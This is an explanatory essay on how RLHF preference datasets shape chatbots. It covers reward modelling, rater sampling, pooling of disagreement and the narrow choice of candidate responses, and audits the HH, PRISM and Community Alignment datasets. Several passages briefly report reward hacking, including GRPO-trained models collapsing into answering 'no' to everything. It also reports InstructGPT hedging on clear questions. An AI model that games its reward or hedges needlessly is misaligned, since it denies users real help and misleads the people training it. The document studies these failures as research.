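# Whose Values Reach AI Models: The Limits of Human-Feedback Datasets and the Alternative of Asking Users Directly

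## How preference datasets train a chatbot, and the objection to them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to produce responses that people are likely to prefer. Developers first train the model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. But a plausible continuation is often unhelpful. For example, the most likely text after a question may be another question. Developers therefore add further stages of training. In one, they show people several responses to the same prompt, ask which is best, and use the choices to adjust the model. These people, usually paid contractors, are called raters, and the stored prompts, responses and choices are called a preference dataset.

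Critics of preference datasets object that a few people, paid to choose once, decide how a chatbot treats everybody else, and that much of the variety in what people value never reaches the model. The usual remedy is to ask the users, and to keep asking them. Both the complaint and the remedy combine several ideas, and telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

### One prompt through the pipeline

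*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." The developer starts with a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples. Engineers run it on the prompt several times to produce candidate responses, which differ because the model picks each word partly by chance. One response might offer comfort in the user's faith, while another might observe that healing takes time. If a rater reads both and picks the one about healing, the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response become a row in the dataset.

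Nobody could collect such rows for every prompt a chatbot will ever meet. The developer therefore fits a second model to the rows, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward r. The fitting uses a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, calls the backbone of reward modelling:

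`P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))`

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks either is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Engineers fit the model by making the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This term is 0.13 for a row where the chosen response already leads by two points. It is 2.13 for a row where the chosen response trails by two, and that row has a much larger effect on how the scores are adjusted.

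The formula has no term for who is choosing, so the same r applies to everyone. If seven raters in ten pick the secular condolence over the religious one, the fitted scores put the secular one about 0.85 points ahead. The gap would be the same if a single person picked the secular one seven times in ten.

In the last stage the chatbot answers fresh prompts with no rater present. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is:

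`maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )`

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability of that response under the model in training, and π_start(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on the kind of responses raters saw. A high score may mean very little for responses unlike those, and an unrestrained algorithm will find such responses, a failure known as reward hacking. The smaller β is, the further the chatbot can move from its starting point to raise its score. With β at 0.02, a response that training has made a thousand times more probable loses only about 0.14 points.

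Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Training makes each chosen response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model, so the raters' choices matter as much as they do with a reward model.

### InstructGPT

The standard historical example is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made it out of GPT-3, a plain text predictor. (The value of 0.02 for β comes from there.)

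OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test, much of which was scored by how often they agreed with the researchers. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement, both on which texts were sensitive and on which responses were better. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a voluntary survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

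The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts. Four fifths came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface and the rest from the contractors. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, so there were far more pairs than prompts. Over 96% of the material was in English.

OpenAI asked raters to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, rather than simply pick the response they liked. It gave them written instructions and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. When raters were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. So when these criteria conflicted, the same raters would have had to choose differently at the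 two stages.

InstructGPT hedged even when the answer was fairly clear. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility.

The method worked very well by the raters' own judgement. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons.

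Ouyang and colleagues tested in two ways whether these preferences were just the tastes of 40 people. They hired a separate set of raters who had produced no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones. They also split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6%, only slightly below the 72.4% for raters whose data was used in training. These results are decent evidence that the reward model had learned more than individual quirks. They are weaker evidence about values, because the new raters came from the same vendors as the old ones and few of the prompts used to train the reward model concerned values. Only 1.1% asked for a moral judgement and 7.7% for opinionated content, and people who agree on whether a summary is accurate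 may still disagree about what to tell someone in mourning.

### What "static" and "costly" mean

A preference dataset is static. The developer collects comparisons, fits a reward model to them and freezes it, then trains the chatbot on the model's scores. If the raters or anyone else later change their minds, the reward stays the same.

The description fits any single reward model better than it fits a company's whole history. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the cycle, collecting comparisons on the newest model and fitting a new reward model to them. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, describes weekly deliveries of data under contract and cites 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2. Developers repeat the collection mostly for a technical reason. Models write differently, so comparisons of an older model's responses are a poorer guide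 to the current model's. The new comparisons can come from the same pool of raters under the same instructions, so they can keep the dataset up to date with the model without tracking changes in what people value.

Human comparisons are expensive, both individually and to organise. For the Community Alignment dataset, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues report hourly pay of $28 to $90, depending on the rater's education and country. If a comparison takes three minutes, pay alone comes to between $1.40 and $4.50. That is within the range of $1 to $10 or more that Lambert estimates for one piece of human preference data in *Lecture 7* of his course. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000 over six weeks. Buyers expect to discard much of the early batches, and probably waste millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model.

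Labels from an AI model cost far less. The following figures come from different years and different tasks, and none is a market price.

| Source | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), on summaries of Reddit posts | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Lambert, general estimate | $1 to $10 or more | under $0.01 |

The human figure of $0.67 comes from pricing 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's rate of $0.11 per 50 words. It omits the cost of training raters and the higher price of experts, and the comparison also omits the cost of setting up the AI labelling. Still, the gap is about ten to one in the earlier estimate and at least a hundred to one in the later one, which is too large for these omissions to account for.

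Cost limits how much the data can show about disagreement between raters. For most of the InstructGPT comparisons, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to cost. With one rater per comparison, nobody can tell whether other raters would have agreed. Having ten people judge each comparison would show this, but would cost ten times as much.

### Human comparisons in late 2026

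Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. The most prominent alternative is AI feedback, in which a language model takes the rater's place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers a to b in the Bradley-Terry set-up with the probability that an AI model does. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Whether the substitution is harmless depends on how closely the AI's choices match people's and on the downstream effects of its biases. Results suggest that AI feedback can match RLHF on summarising and dialogue.

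An AI judge needs criteria, which a written specification can provide. In Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. The model first uses them to criticise and revise its own responses, and engineers train it on the revisions. Then a model compares pairs of responses against a principle, and its choices train the preference model that supplies the reward. Anthropic still uses a constitution, though Lambert notes that its techniques have changed substantially since. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave.

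Rubrics do something similar for one prompt at a time. If a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts to exhibit, the rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture, and give extra credit for engaging prose. A supervising model can write the rubric, and an AI judge can apply it.

Automatically checkable rewards do not rely on opinion. A program confirms that the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or that a piece of code passes its tests. These rewards do not work for the grieving user, because there is no correct answer to check a reply against.

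Lambert writes in his 2026 slides that AI feedback eventually became the default method and that AI-generated text has largely replaced human-written demonstrations. The evidence he gives on preference data is more mixed. Academic studies find that AI labels perform comparably to human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some later studies get the best results by sending hard cases to people and the bulk to AI. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more systematically biased. This is one researcher's account, and the laboratories' own documents do not settle how much human comparison remains. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Outsiders also cannot check how far a published specification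 governs a model's behaviour, because the steps from specification to data and from data to behaviour are, he says, largely unaudited.

So a critic in 2026 should not treat raters' choices as the whole of a chatbot's training. But using AI labels instead removes most of the cost without answering the criticism. It does not settle whether the labels express the judgement of the people who wrote the principles or of those who supplied the text and choices from which the AI judge learned. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) objects to constitutions as much as to preference datasets, because both can reach closure, the point at which a specification stops updating from the activity it governs.

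### Preferences, values, and whose they are

Each entry in a preference dataset records that one person, on one occasion, put one response above another. A value is a standard that someone brings to many such choices, like honesty, piety or a dislike of being patronised. A value may explain the choice, but Spizzirri lists other explanations that would produce the same entry: a passing whim, conformity, a misreading of the options, or an attempt to influence the future system.

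Paid rating adds a further gap, because the InstructGPT contractors chose what they thought a stranger wanted, under rules that OpenAI had written. The dataset therefore records raters' guesses at users' preferences, shaped by their employer's priorities. Lambert adds that the chosen response is often only the best of those shown, and that the data looks the same even though all of them may be poor.

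The people involved are also easy to run together. Ouyang and colleagues were unusually plain about this, and said that their method aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers. They separate several parties whose wishes can differ:

- Raters produce the choices, without seeing the context in which anyone will use the response.
- Researchers write the instructions and rule on the hard cases.
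- Customers, who were businesses and developers in OpenAI's case, send the prompts. They came off a waiting list that OpenAI had first seeded with its own employees.
- End users talk to whatever the customer builds. A customer may want them to spend as long as possible on its platform, which is not necessarily what they want.
- The wider public includes people who never touch the system and live with its effects.

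Asking users directly means consulting them instead of raters, but it still leaves out the rest of the public.

### Five claims and three changes

The objection to preference datasets combines at least five claims. Each could be true even if the others were false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. *Developers ask the wrong people.* This is a complaint about sampling. A few dozen contractors, picked partly for agreeing with the researchers, may differ from the population that uses the chatbot.
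2. *Raters see too narrow a choice.* If every candidate response to the grieving user is secular, the most devout rater in the world cannot record a wish for a religious one. Zhang and colleagues compare it to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. A perfectly representative sample of raters would not help.
3. *The answers do not measure values.* Raters may respond to length, mood or wording, and may answer differently next week. Lambert observes that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how a question frames them, whereas the theory behind a single reward score assumes that they are orderly.
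4. *Pooling erases disagreement.* Fitting one reward model to everybody's choices treats a divided population as one indecisive person, and the minority's preference survives only as noise.
5. *The data go stale.* Opinions move, and so does the world in which people hold them. Spizzirri gives the example of consent. A system trained to seek explicit approval may, once it is part of someone's daily life, obtain approval that the person would never have given without the emotional rapport it has built up. The recorded preference for asking permission is intact, but it no longer protects what it was meant to protect.

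Three remedies are common. Developers could ask different people, such as a representative sample or the users themselves. They could ask continually, so that new answers keep altering the system. Or they could fit a separate model to each person instead of one to all. Developers can make each change without the others, though proposals often combine them in a chatbot that keeps learning from each of its users. A public consultation, for example, asks different people, but only once, and merges their answers. A company that collects thumbs-up clicks every day and pools them is asking continually without modelling individuals. A developer could also fit 40 separate reward models to 40 contractors without ever consulting a user.

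The remedies also address some of the claims better than others. Asking different people addresses the complaint about sampling. Asking continually addresses at least the part of the staleness complaint that fresh opinions can fix. On Spizzirri's view, part of the problem would remain, because people will give the new answers in the old vocabulary. Training a separate model for each person addresses the complaint about pooling, but each model then has to learn from one person's choices alone, which gets expensive at a dollar or more per paid comparison unless users supply the choices for free. None of the three alone addresses the narrow choice or what an answer measures. A bereaved user who gets four secular condolences in a live chat and clicks on the least bad one has told the developer no more than the rater did.

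## Audits of preference datasets: who rates and what they are shown

Anyone who downloads a preference dataset can check two of the five claims: that developers ask the wrong people, and that raters see too narrow a choice. Three public datasets differ enough to be worth comparing. Anthropic released HH ("helpful and harmless") in 2022. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller collection from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Zhang and colleagues collected the largest of the three, Community Alignment, for Meta in 2025, and compiled most of the figures below, including those for HH.

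| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Choices linked to a rater | no | yes | yes |
| Written feedback | none | on whole conversations | on 44% of comparisons |

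The number of comparisons is a poor guide to how many people had a say. In HH, 28 of the 115 raters produced most of the labels. HH also has no record of who made which choice, so nobody can find out from it whether women chose differently from men. As with most of the InstructGPT data, only one rater judged each prompt. PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, but it too has one person per prompt. Community Alignment has the profiles and, for some of its prompts, ten or more raters. (The units differ as well. A comparison in HH is between two responses. Raters in the other two datasets often chose among four, and one choice among four yields three pairs for training.)

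### Different raters, different winners

PRISM's participants first completed a survey, which asked for details such as their age, religion and education. They described their values in their own words, wrote a short instruction telling an AI how to behave, and marked on a slider how important they found various qualities in a chatbot. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. This is a slight difficulty for critics of preference datasets, who want models to reflect people's values, since people evidently disagree about whether that matters much.

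Participants then held live conversations, with a target of six each: two on any topic, two on something related to their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Not everyone kept to the target, so the model ranking described below uses only the 1,246 participants who held equal numbers of each kind. In each conversation, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what counts as a good response, whereas OpenAI had given its InstructGPT contractors written rules.

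People of different backgrounds raised somewhat different subjects. Older participants, for example, asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender. This makes their ratings harder to compare, since a model might do badly with one group only because it knows little about that group's favourite topics. But the subjects also overlapped a lot. Fourteen participants, seven religious and seven not, asked in effect whether God exists. Even within clusters of near-identical questions like that one, people preferred different responses.

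Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by turning the ratings into head-to-head wins and applying a method related to PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search results. The ranking depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among American participants, a small Llama model fell seven among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial topics and poorly in the unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Each of these shifts is weak evidence by itself, because rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy, the top ten models differed little, and dividing 1,246 people by region makes fairly small groups.

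Kirk and colleagues used a simulation to address the complaint about sampling more directly. They drew a panel of people from the American participants, let the panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited everybody else. They repeated this many times with panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample, and with panels of 100 drawn only from men, from white people, or from people aged 45 and over. They considered one kind of panel better than another if it was at least as likely to reach any given level of average satisfaction.

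Small panels picked a poor model more often than large ones did. Panels of men picked models that served the American sample as a whole less well than the models picked by mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels appeared to do better than representative panels when judged by the average satisfaction of the whole sample, but non-white participants did worse under them. A developer who checked only the average would have concluded that the all-white panel was the right one to hire.

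Even the most popular model was usually not a participant's first choice. When it was among the four shown, an American participant rated it highest at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but the share would be smaller if participants could choose among all 21 models. Better sampling can change which model wins, but the winner will still lack majority support if no model has it.

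These results come from English-speaking crowdworkers who skewed white, Western and educated, and who rated models from late 2023 that were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer. The rankings are therefore only of historical interest. The simulation remains useful because its logic applies to any set of models that people disagree about.

### Training on one group's ratings

PRISM's participants judged finished models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choice of raters also changes a model trained on their ratings. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. All the prompts were about gender, and many were hostile. One asked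 why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. The responses came from a small model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed on 85% of the responses. Some of the disagreement followed demographic lines. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. These percentages are changes in odds, so the differences in the share of people who agree are smaller. If 40% of women agree that a response is toxic, 18% lower odds mean that about 35% of men do. If 40% of white participants find a response emotionally aware,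 44% higher odds mean that about 49% of Black participants do. Most other demographic differences that the researchers tested were not statistically significant, including all of those between Americans and Germans.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small open models on the ratings of one group at a time, using direct preference optimisation and equal numbers of ratings per group. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored their outputs from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

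The choice of raters affects the trained model by a few points in a hundred, but the direction of the differences is harder to interpret. In all three contrasts, the model trained on the more lenient group's ratings was scored as more toxic or less emotionally aware. This may be because people who approve of most responses provide fewer examples of what to avoid. The results do not show that Black participants' ratings teach a model to be less emotionally aware. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and two human experts who checked it on 50 responses agreed with it about 85% of the time. If Black and white participants differ about what emotional awareness is, as their ratings suggest, a single judge's scores will favour the group whose idea is closer to the standard the judge applies.

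Ali and colleagues also varied what happens to the ratings before training. They compared five ways of handling disagreement, by how far each lowered the toxicity score of the trained models:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater at random | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

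The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating lowered toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating also gives the model more pairs to learn from, which could also explain the result, while requiring unanimity discards about six responses in seven. Majority voting works badly with three raters and a five-point scale because all three will often give different answers. The researchers broke these ties at random, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than picking one rater. Averaging, like voting, reduces each response to a single label, yet it came within 0.013 of keeping everything. The benefit seems to come from using all the ratings, whether or not the training data preserves the differences between raters.

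The result for rating scales has a similar weakness. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for a yes-or-no scale. But the researchers created the two coarser scales by merging categories of the five-point ratings, and they dropped neutral ratings from the yes-or-no version. The comparison shows that discarding detail after collection makes training somewhat less effective at lowering toxicity, although people who actually faced a yes-or-no question might have answered it differently.

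Still, in these comparisons the raters' gender affected the toxicity score less than how their ratings were handled. Swapping men for women changed the score by 0.035, merging the five-point scale into two points changed it by 0.044, and replacing the full data with a majority vote changed it by 0.084. Engineers make the last two choices, usually without thinking that they are deciding whose values count.

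### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang and colleagues examined the responses rather than the raters. They suspected that language models write such similar answers that raters can seldom express their disagreements. To test this, they needed to know how people's preferences vary when the answers do differ.

They took two dimensions from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found that these account for much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, equality and having a say in decisions.

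The team wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity hacks or a funny wedding toast. For each prompt, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, generated replies reflecting different positions on a value dimension. The team picked one reply from each pole and a balanced one by hand, then added Llama's default reply. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population. Each person saw 20 of the prompts in their own language and chose one of the four replies for each. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the results below come from those prompts.

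A traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1, and each person's score was the average of their choices. The other dimension was scored the same way. In every country the scores clustered around the middle, but there were plenty of people in each of the four corners. Surprisingly, the countries looked much alike, even though these dimensions separate nations in the World Values Survey. This may be because asking for a wedding toast is different from being asked about abortion. If so, a developer who built one chatbot for Italy and another for Brazil would miss most of the variation, which is within each country.

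The scoring may make people look more varied than they are, because the main analysis leaves out every occasion on which someone chose the default Llama reply. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The analysis omits these choices because the default was usually secular or self-expressive itself, so including it would give that side two options out of three. When the choices are included, the scores lean towards self-expression, although a substantial share of people in every country still lean towards survival values. The scores on the traditional dimension remain balanced.

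The omission also leaves few choices per person. Out of 20 prompts, about 14 concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if the split was even. Omitting 61% of those leaves about three choices to determine an American's score on each dimension. Over three prompts, someone who picked at random among the three hand-selected replies would score at least 0.83 or at most 0.17 about 30% of the time, so some of the people in the corners are probably there by chance.

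### How to read the 41%

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply shown to the human participants and judged which side of that reply the answer fell on. When tested on the labelled replies from the survey, GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension. In English, nearly every model's answers fell on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture, and report that the models' responses align with only 41% of human preference scores.

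To get the 41%, the researchers took the lowest score any model got on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the least secular model scored 0.6 and the least self-expressive one scored 0.7, someone at 0.65 and 0.8 would count as aligned, and someone at 0.9 and 0.6 would not. The figure doesn't measure how many people would be satisfied with a model's answer. The popularity of the default reply suggests that share is higher, at least in the United States. The 41% also depends on one or two outlying models, so adding a single fairly traditional model could raise it a lot even if the other 20 stayed the same.

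Zhang and colleagues produced candidate responses the way preference datasets usually do, by running a model several times on the same prompt, and checked how often a set of four contained at least one response expressing a given value. On average, only 15% of the sets had a traditional response and 30% had a survival-oriented one. The amount of randomness made no consistent difference, since more randomness changes the wording but the responses still tend to express the same outlook. For example, all four of GPT-4o's replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

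Language made some difference. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models stayed mostly in the same corner, though less tightly, while in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, one Llama model focused on civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but on Wikipedia being free, accurate and time-saving in Hindi. The models can therefore write other kinds of answer, but their default behaviour keeps those answers out of the candidate sets.

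### Why training cannot recover an option nobody saw

This matters for training when, for example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Suppose a model offers the comfort of faith in one reply out of 25, independently each time. A set of four replies then contains a religious one about 15% of the time. In the other 85%, raters choose among secular condolences, and a devout rater picks whichever seems warmest or shortest.

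Fitting a reward model to one of those rows adds −log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) to the total that training minimises, where a and b are both secular replies. The score of a religious reply, r(c), does not appear in that term, so the row would fit equally well if r(c) were ten points above the others or ten below. The finished reward model will still score c, as it does any text, but that score will be a guess based on choices people made between other replies to other prompts. If religious replies are rare in those comparisons too, nobody's view of them has much influence on the guess.

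A developer who wants to represent devout users must first show raters some religious replies. Without them, recruiting a thousand devout raters or training a separate reward model for each would not reveal whether those raters prefer such replies. The narrow choice of replies is therefore a more basic problem than how raters are sampled or how their ratings are pooled, because the remedies for both depend on raters seeing the relevant replies.

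### Asking for variety

Zhang and colleagues propose a simple remedy. They ask the model once for four responses "that represent diverse values" instead of running it four times separately. The model generates each response with the earlier ones in its context, so a religious reply makes a second one less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. Although the instruction doesn't specify any particular values, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. For the procrastinating user, one of GPT-4o's new replies suggested spending just five minutes on the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

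To test whether the variety helps with training, they built three datasets from the opening messages in PRISM. The first had four answers to each message that Llama 3.3 generated separately, the second kept PRISM's original answers from its 21 models, and the third had four deliberately varied answers that Llama wrote together. A GPT-4o judge then acted as a rater with a single fixed value, such as traditionalism, and chose the answer in each set that best matched it. The team trained two Llama models on the judge's choices and had the same judge compare their new answers with those from before training. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect.

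They did this for all four values and with four methods: putting ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt, imitating the preferred answers, direct preference optimisation, and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. These are the win rates for direct preference optimisation on the larger Llama model:

| Value to learn | One model, separate answers | 21 models, separate answers | One model, varied answers |
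|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The middle column shows that PRISM's use of answers from 21 different models was only slightly better for learning these values than running one model four times. Using different models added little variety in values, whereas giving a single model one sentence of instruction added a lot.

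Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect as a jump from near chance to around 70% to 90% for the methods that retrain the model. That is accurate for three of the four values but too high for the secular-rational one, where the varied answers gave win rates between 55% and 70%, probably because the models were already secular and had less to learn. "Near chance" also slightly understates the results for the ordinary datasets, which reached 68% in their best case. Putting examples in the prompt worked much less well than retraining. When the team tried to steer the smaller model towards survival values that way, the model won only 43% of comparisons, even with varied examples.

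In GRPO, the model earns a reward when the judge rates its answer above the stored ones, with the usual penalty β for drifting from its starting point. When this penalty was weak, models learning traditional or survival values from PRISM's original answers, which offered little to learn from, ended up replying "no" to almost everything. This is reward hacking, and the team had to raise β to prevent it, which also limits how much the model can learn.

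### How far the training tests carry

GPT-4o, which served as the judge, is an imperfect stand-in for a person with traditional values. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with them 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. Its errors matter less than one might expect, because the same judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results. The experiment tested whether training could teach a model the judge's preferences, whatever they were. Training mostly failed to do this when the candidate answers were ordinary ones.

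The judge's consistency is a bigger concern, and it affects the two halves of the result differently. The judge applied one criterion thousands of times, whereas a real person is traditional about only some things, also cares about length and tone, and has off days. If training on ordinary candidate sets fails even with such a consistent rater, it will hardly do better with people, so the negative result is convincing. The positive result for varied sets is less convincing, because win rates of 80% or more with an ideal rater may shrink a good deal with human ones. Zhang and colleagues also call their positive result the weaker of the two, but because they tested only two dimensions of value. Those dimensions do not cover humour or bluntness, for example, so the experiments cannot show whether ordinary candidate sets would be adequate for someone who wants a chatbot to tell them off for procrastinating.

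The models are also old. The newest Claude in the study is 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, which has since been replaced by several generations. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate study by Jiang and colleagues (2025), who collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers. This suggests that the uniformity was not limited to the 60 prompts, but that study also tested models of that period. The 41% and the 15% describe those models, and the prompts would have to be run again before either figure could be applied to the models of late 2026. The argument about missing comparisons does not depend on these figures, because it applies whenever the candidates are alike.

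### Which faults a better dataset can repair

The narrow choice of responses is the easiest problem to fix, because asking for varied answers takes no extra effort. In Community Alignment, raters saw three varied responses and one default on the first turn of each conversation, and four varied responses on later turns. But four in ten sets still had no traditional response, and a model can only offer points of view that it is able to write. In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues also let about 200 people in each country write the reply they would have liked. This removes the limit but requires much more work from participants.

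Recruiting representative raters is hard even for a company with Meta's money. Meta's team gave its vendor targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education in each country, but 69% of the raters in India were men. Raters over 55 struggled so much with the software that many needed help by live video call. The instructions and written explanations were all in English, so the Hindi and Italian comparisons come from people who also read English. After a second round of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, the researchers could extract a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They gave up on balancing it by education, and only 8% of the American raters had stopped at secondary school or earlier. YouGov's survey was representative, but it asked each person for only 20 clicks. Holding dozens of conversations with a chatbot and explaining one's choices is a job, so the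 raters will resemble people who take such jobs more than they resemble the general public.

A dataset can also preserve disagreement if the developer pays several people to judge the same prompt. Community Alignment includes such judgments for 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers tell whether people disagree with one another or are individually undecided. But these shared prompts are rather mild, because Llama wrote them under instructions to avoid politics, physical health, and mental or emotional health. They would probably not have included the grieving user's prompt. Raters could bring up religion or politics in their own prompts, but then nobody else judged the same responses.

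Even when a dataset records disagreement, developers can discard it in training. A developer can fit one reward model to all 3,603 raters of Community Alignment, and the model will not represent their differences. The data can also go out of date. Community Alignment was collected in two waves five months apart, but the second wave was for recruiting groups that the first had missed, not for asking the same people whether they had changed their minds.

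## Repeat ratings and open answers: what a rating measures

The third of the five claims against preference datasets is that the answers do not measure values. Even if a developer hires a perfectly representative panel and shows it properly varied responses, the choices may reveal little about what its members value, because some may have clicked at random or followed the wording of the question. Testing this claim requires asking the same person again or letting people explain what they want.

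### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and disagreement

Survey researchers had met this problem by 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier answer hardly predicted the later one, apparently because many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change greatly once "I don't know" is an option.

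The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). People often have no ready-made ranking of the options, so they form one when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind, and these depend on how the question is asked. For example, people will choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. They also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. Preferences formed this way still carry some information about what matters to a person, but they may change if the question is asked differently.

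In a real disagreement, each person would give the same answer if asked again. Suppose seven raters in ten choose a secular condolence and three choose a religious one. The panel may be divided, with each rater making the same choice every time, or all ten may be undecided, each with a 70% chance of choosing the secular reply on any occasion. If the raters answered again, their second answers would always match their first on a divided panel, but only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) on an undecided one. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from one round of answers to this prompt, and the difference matters because only a divided panel has two groups that a system needs to serve.

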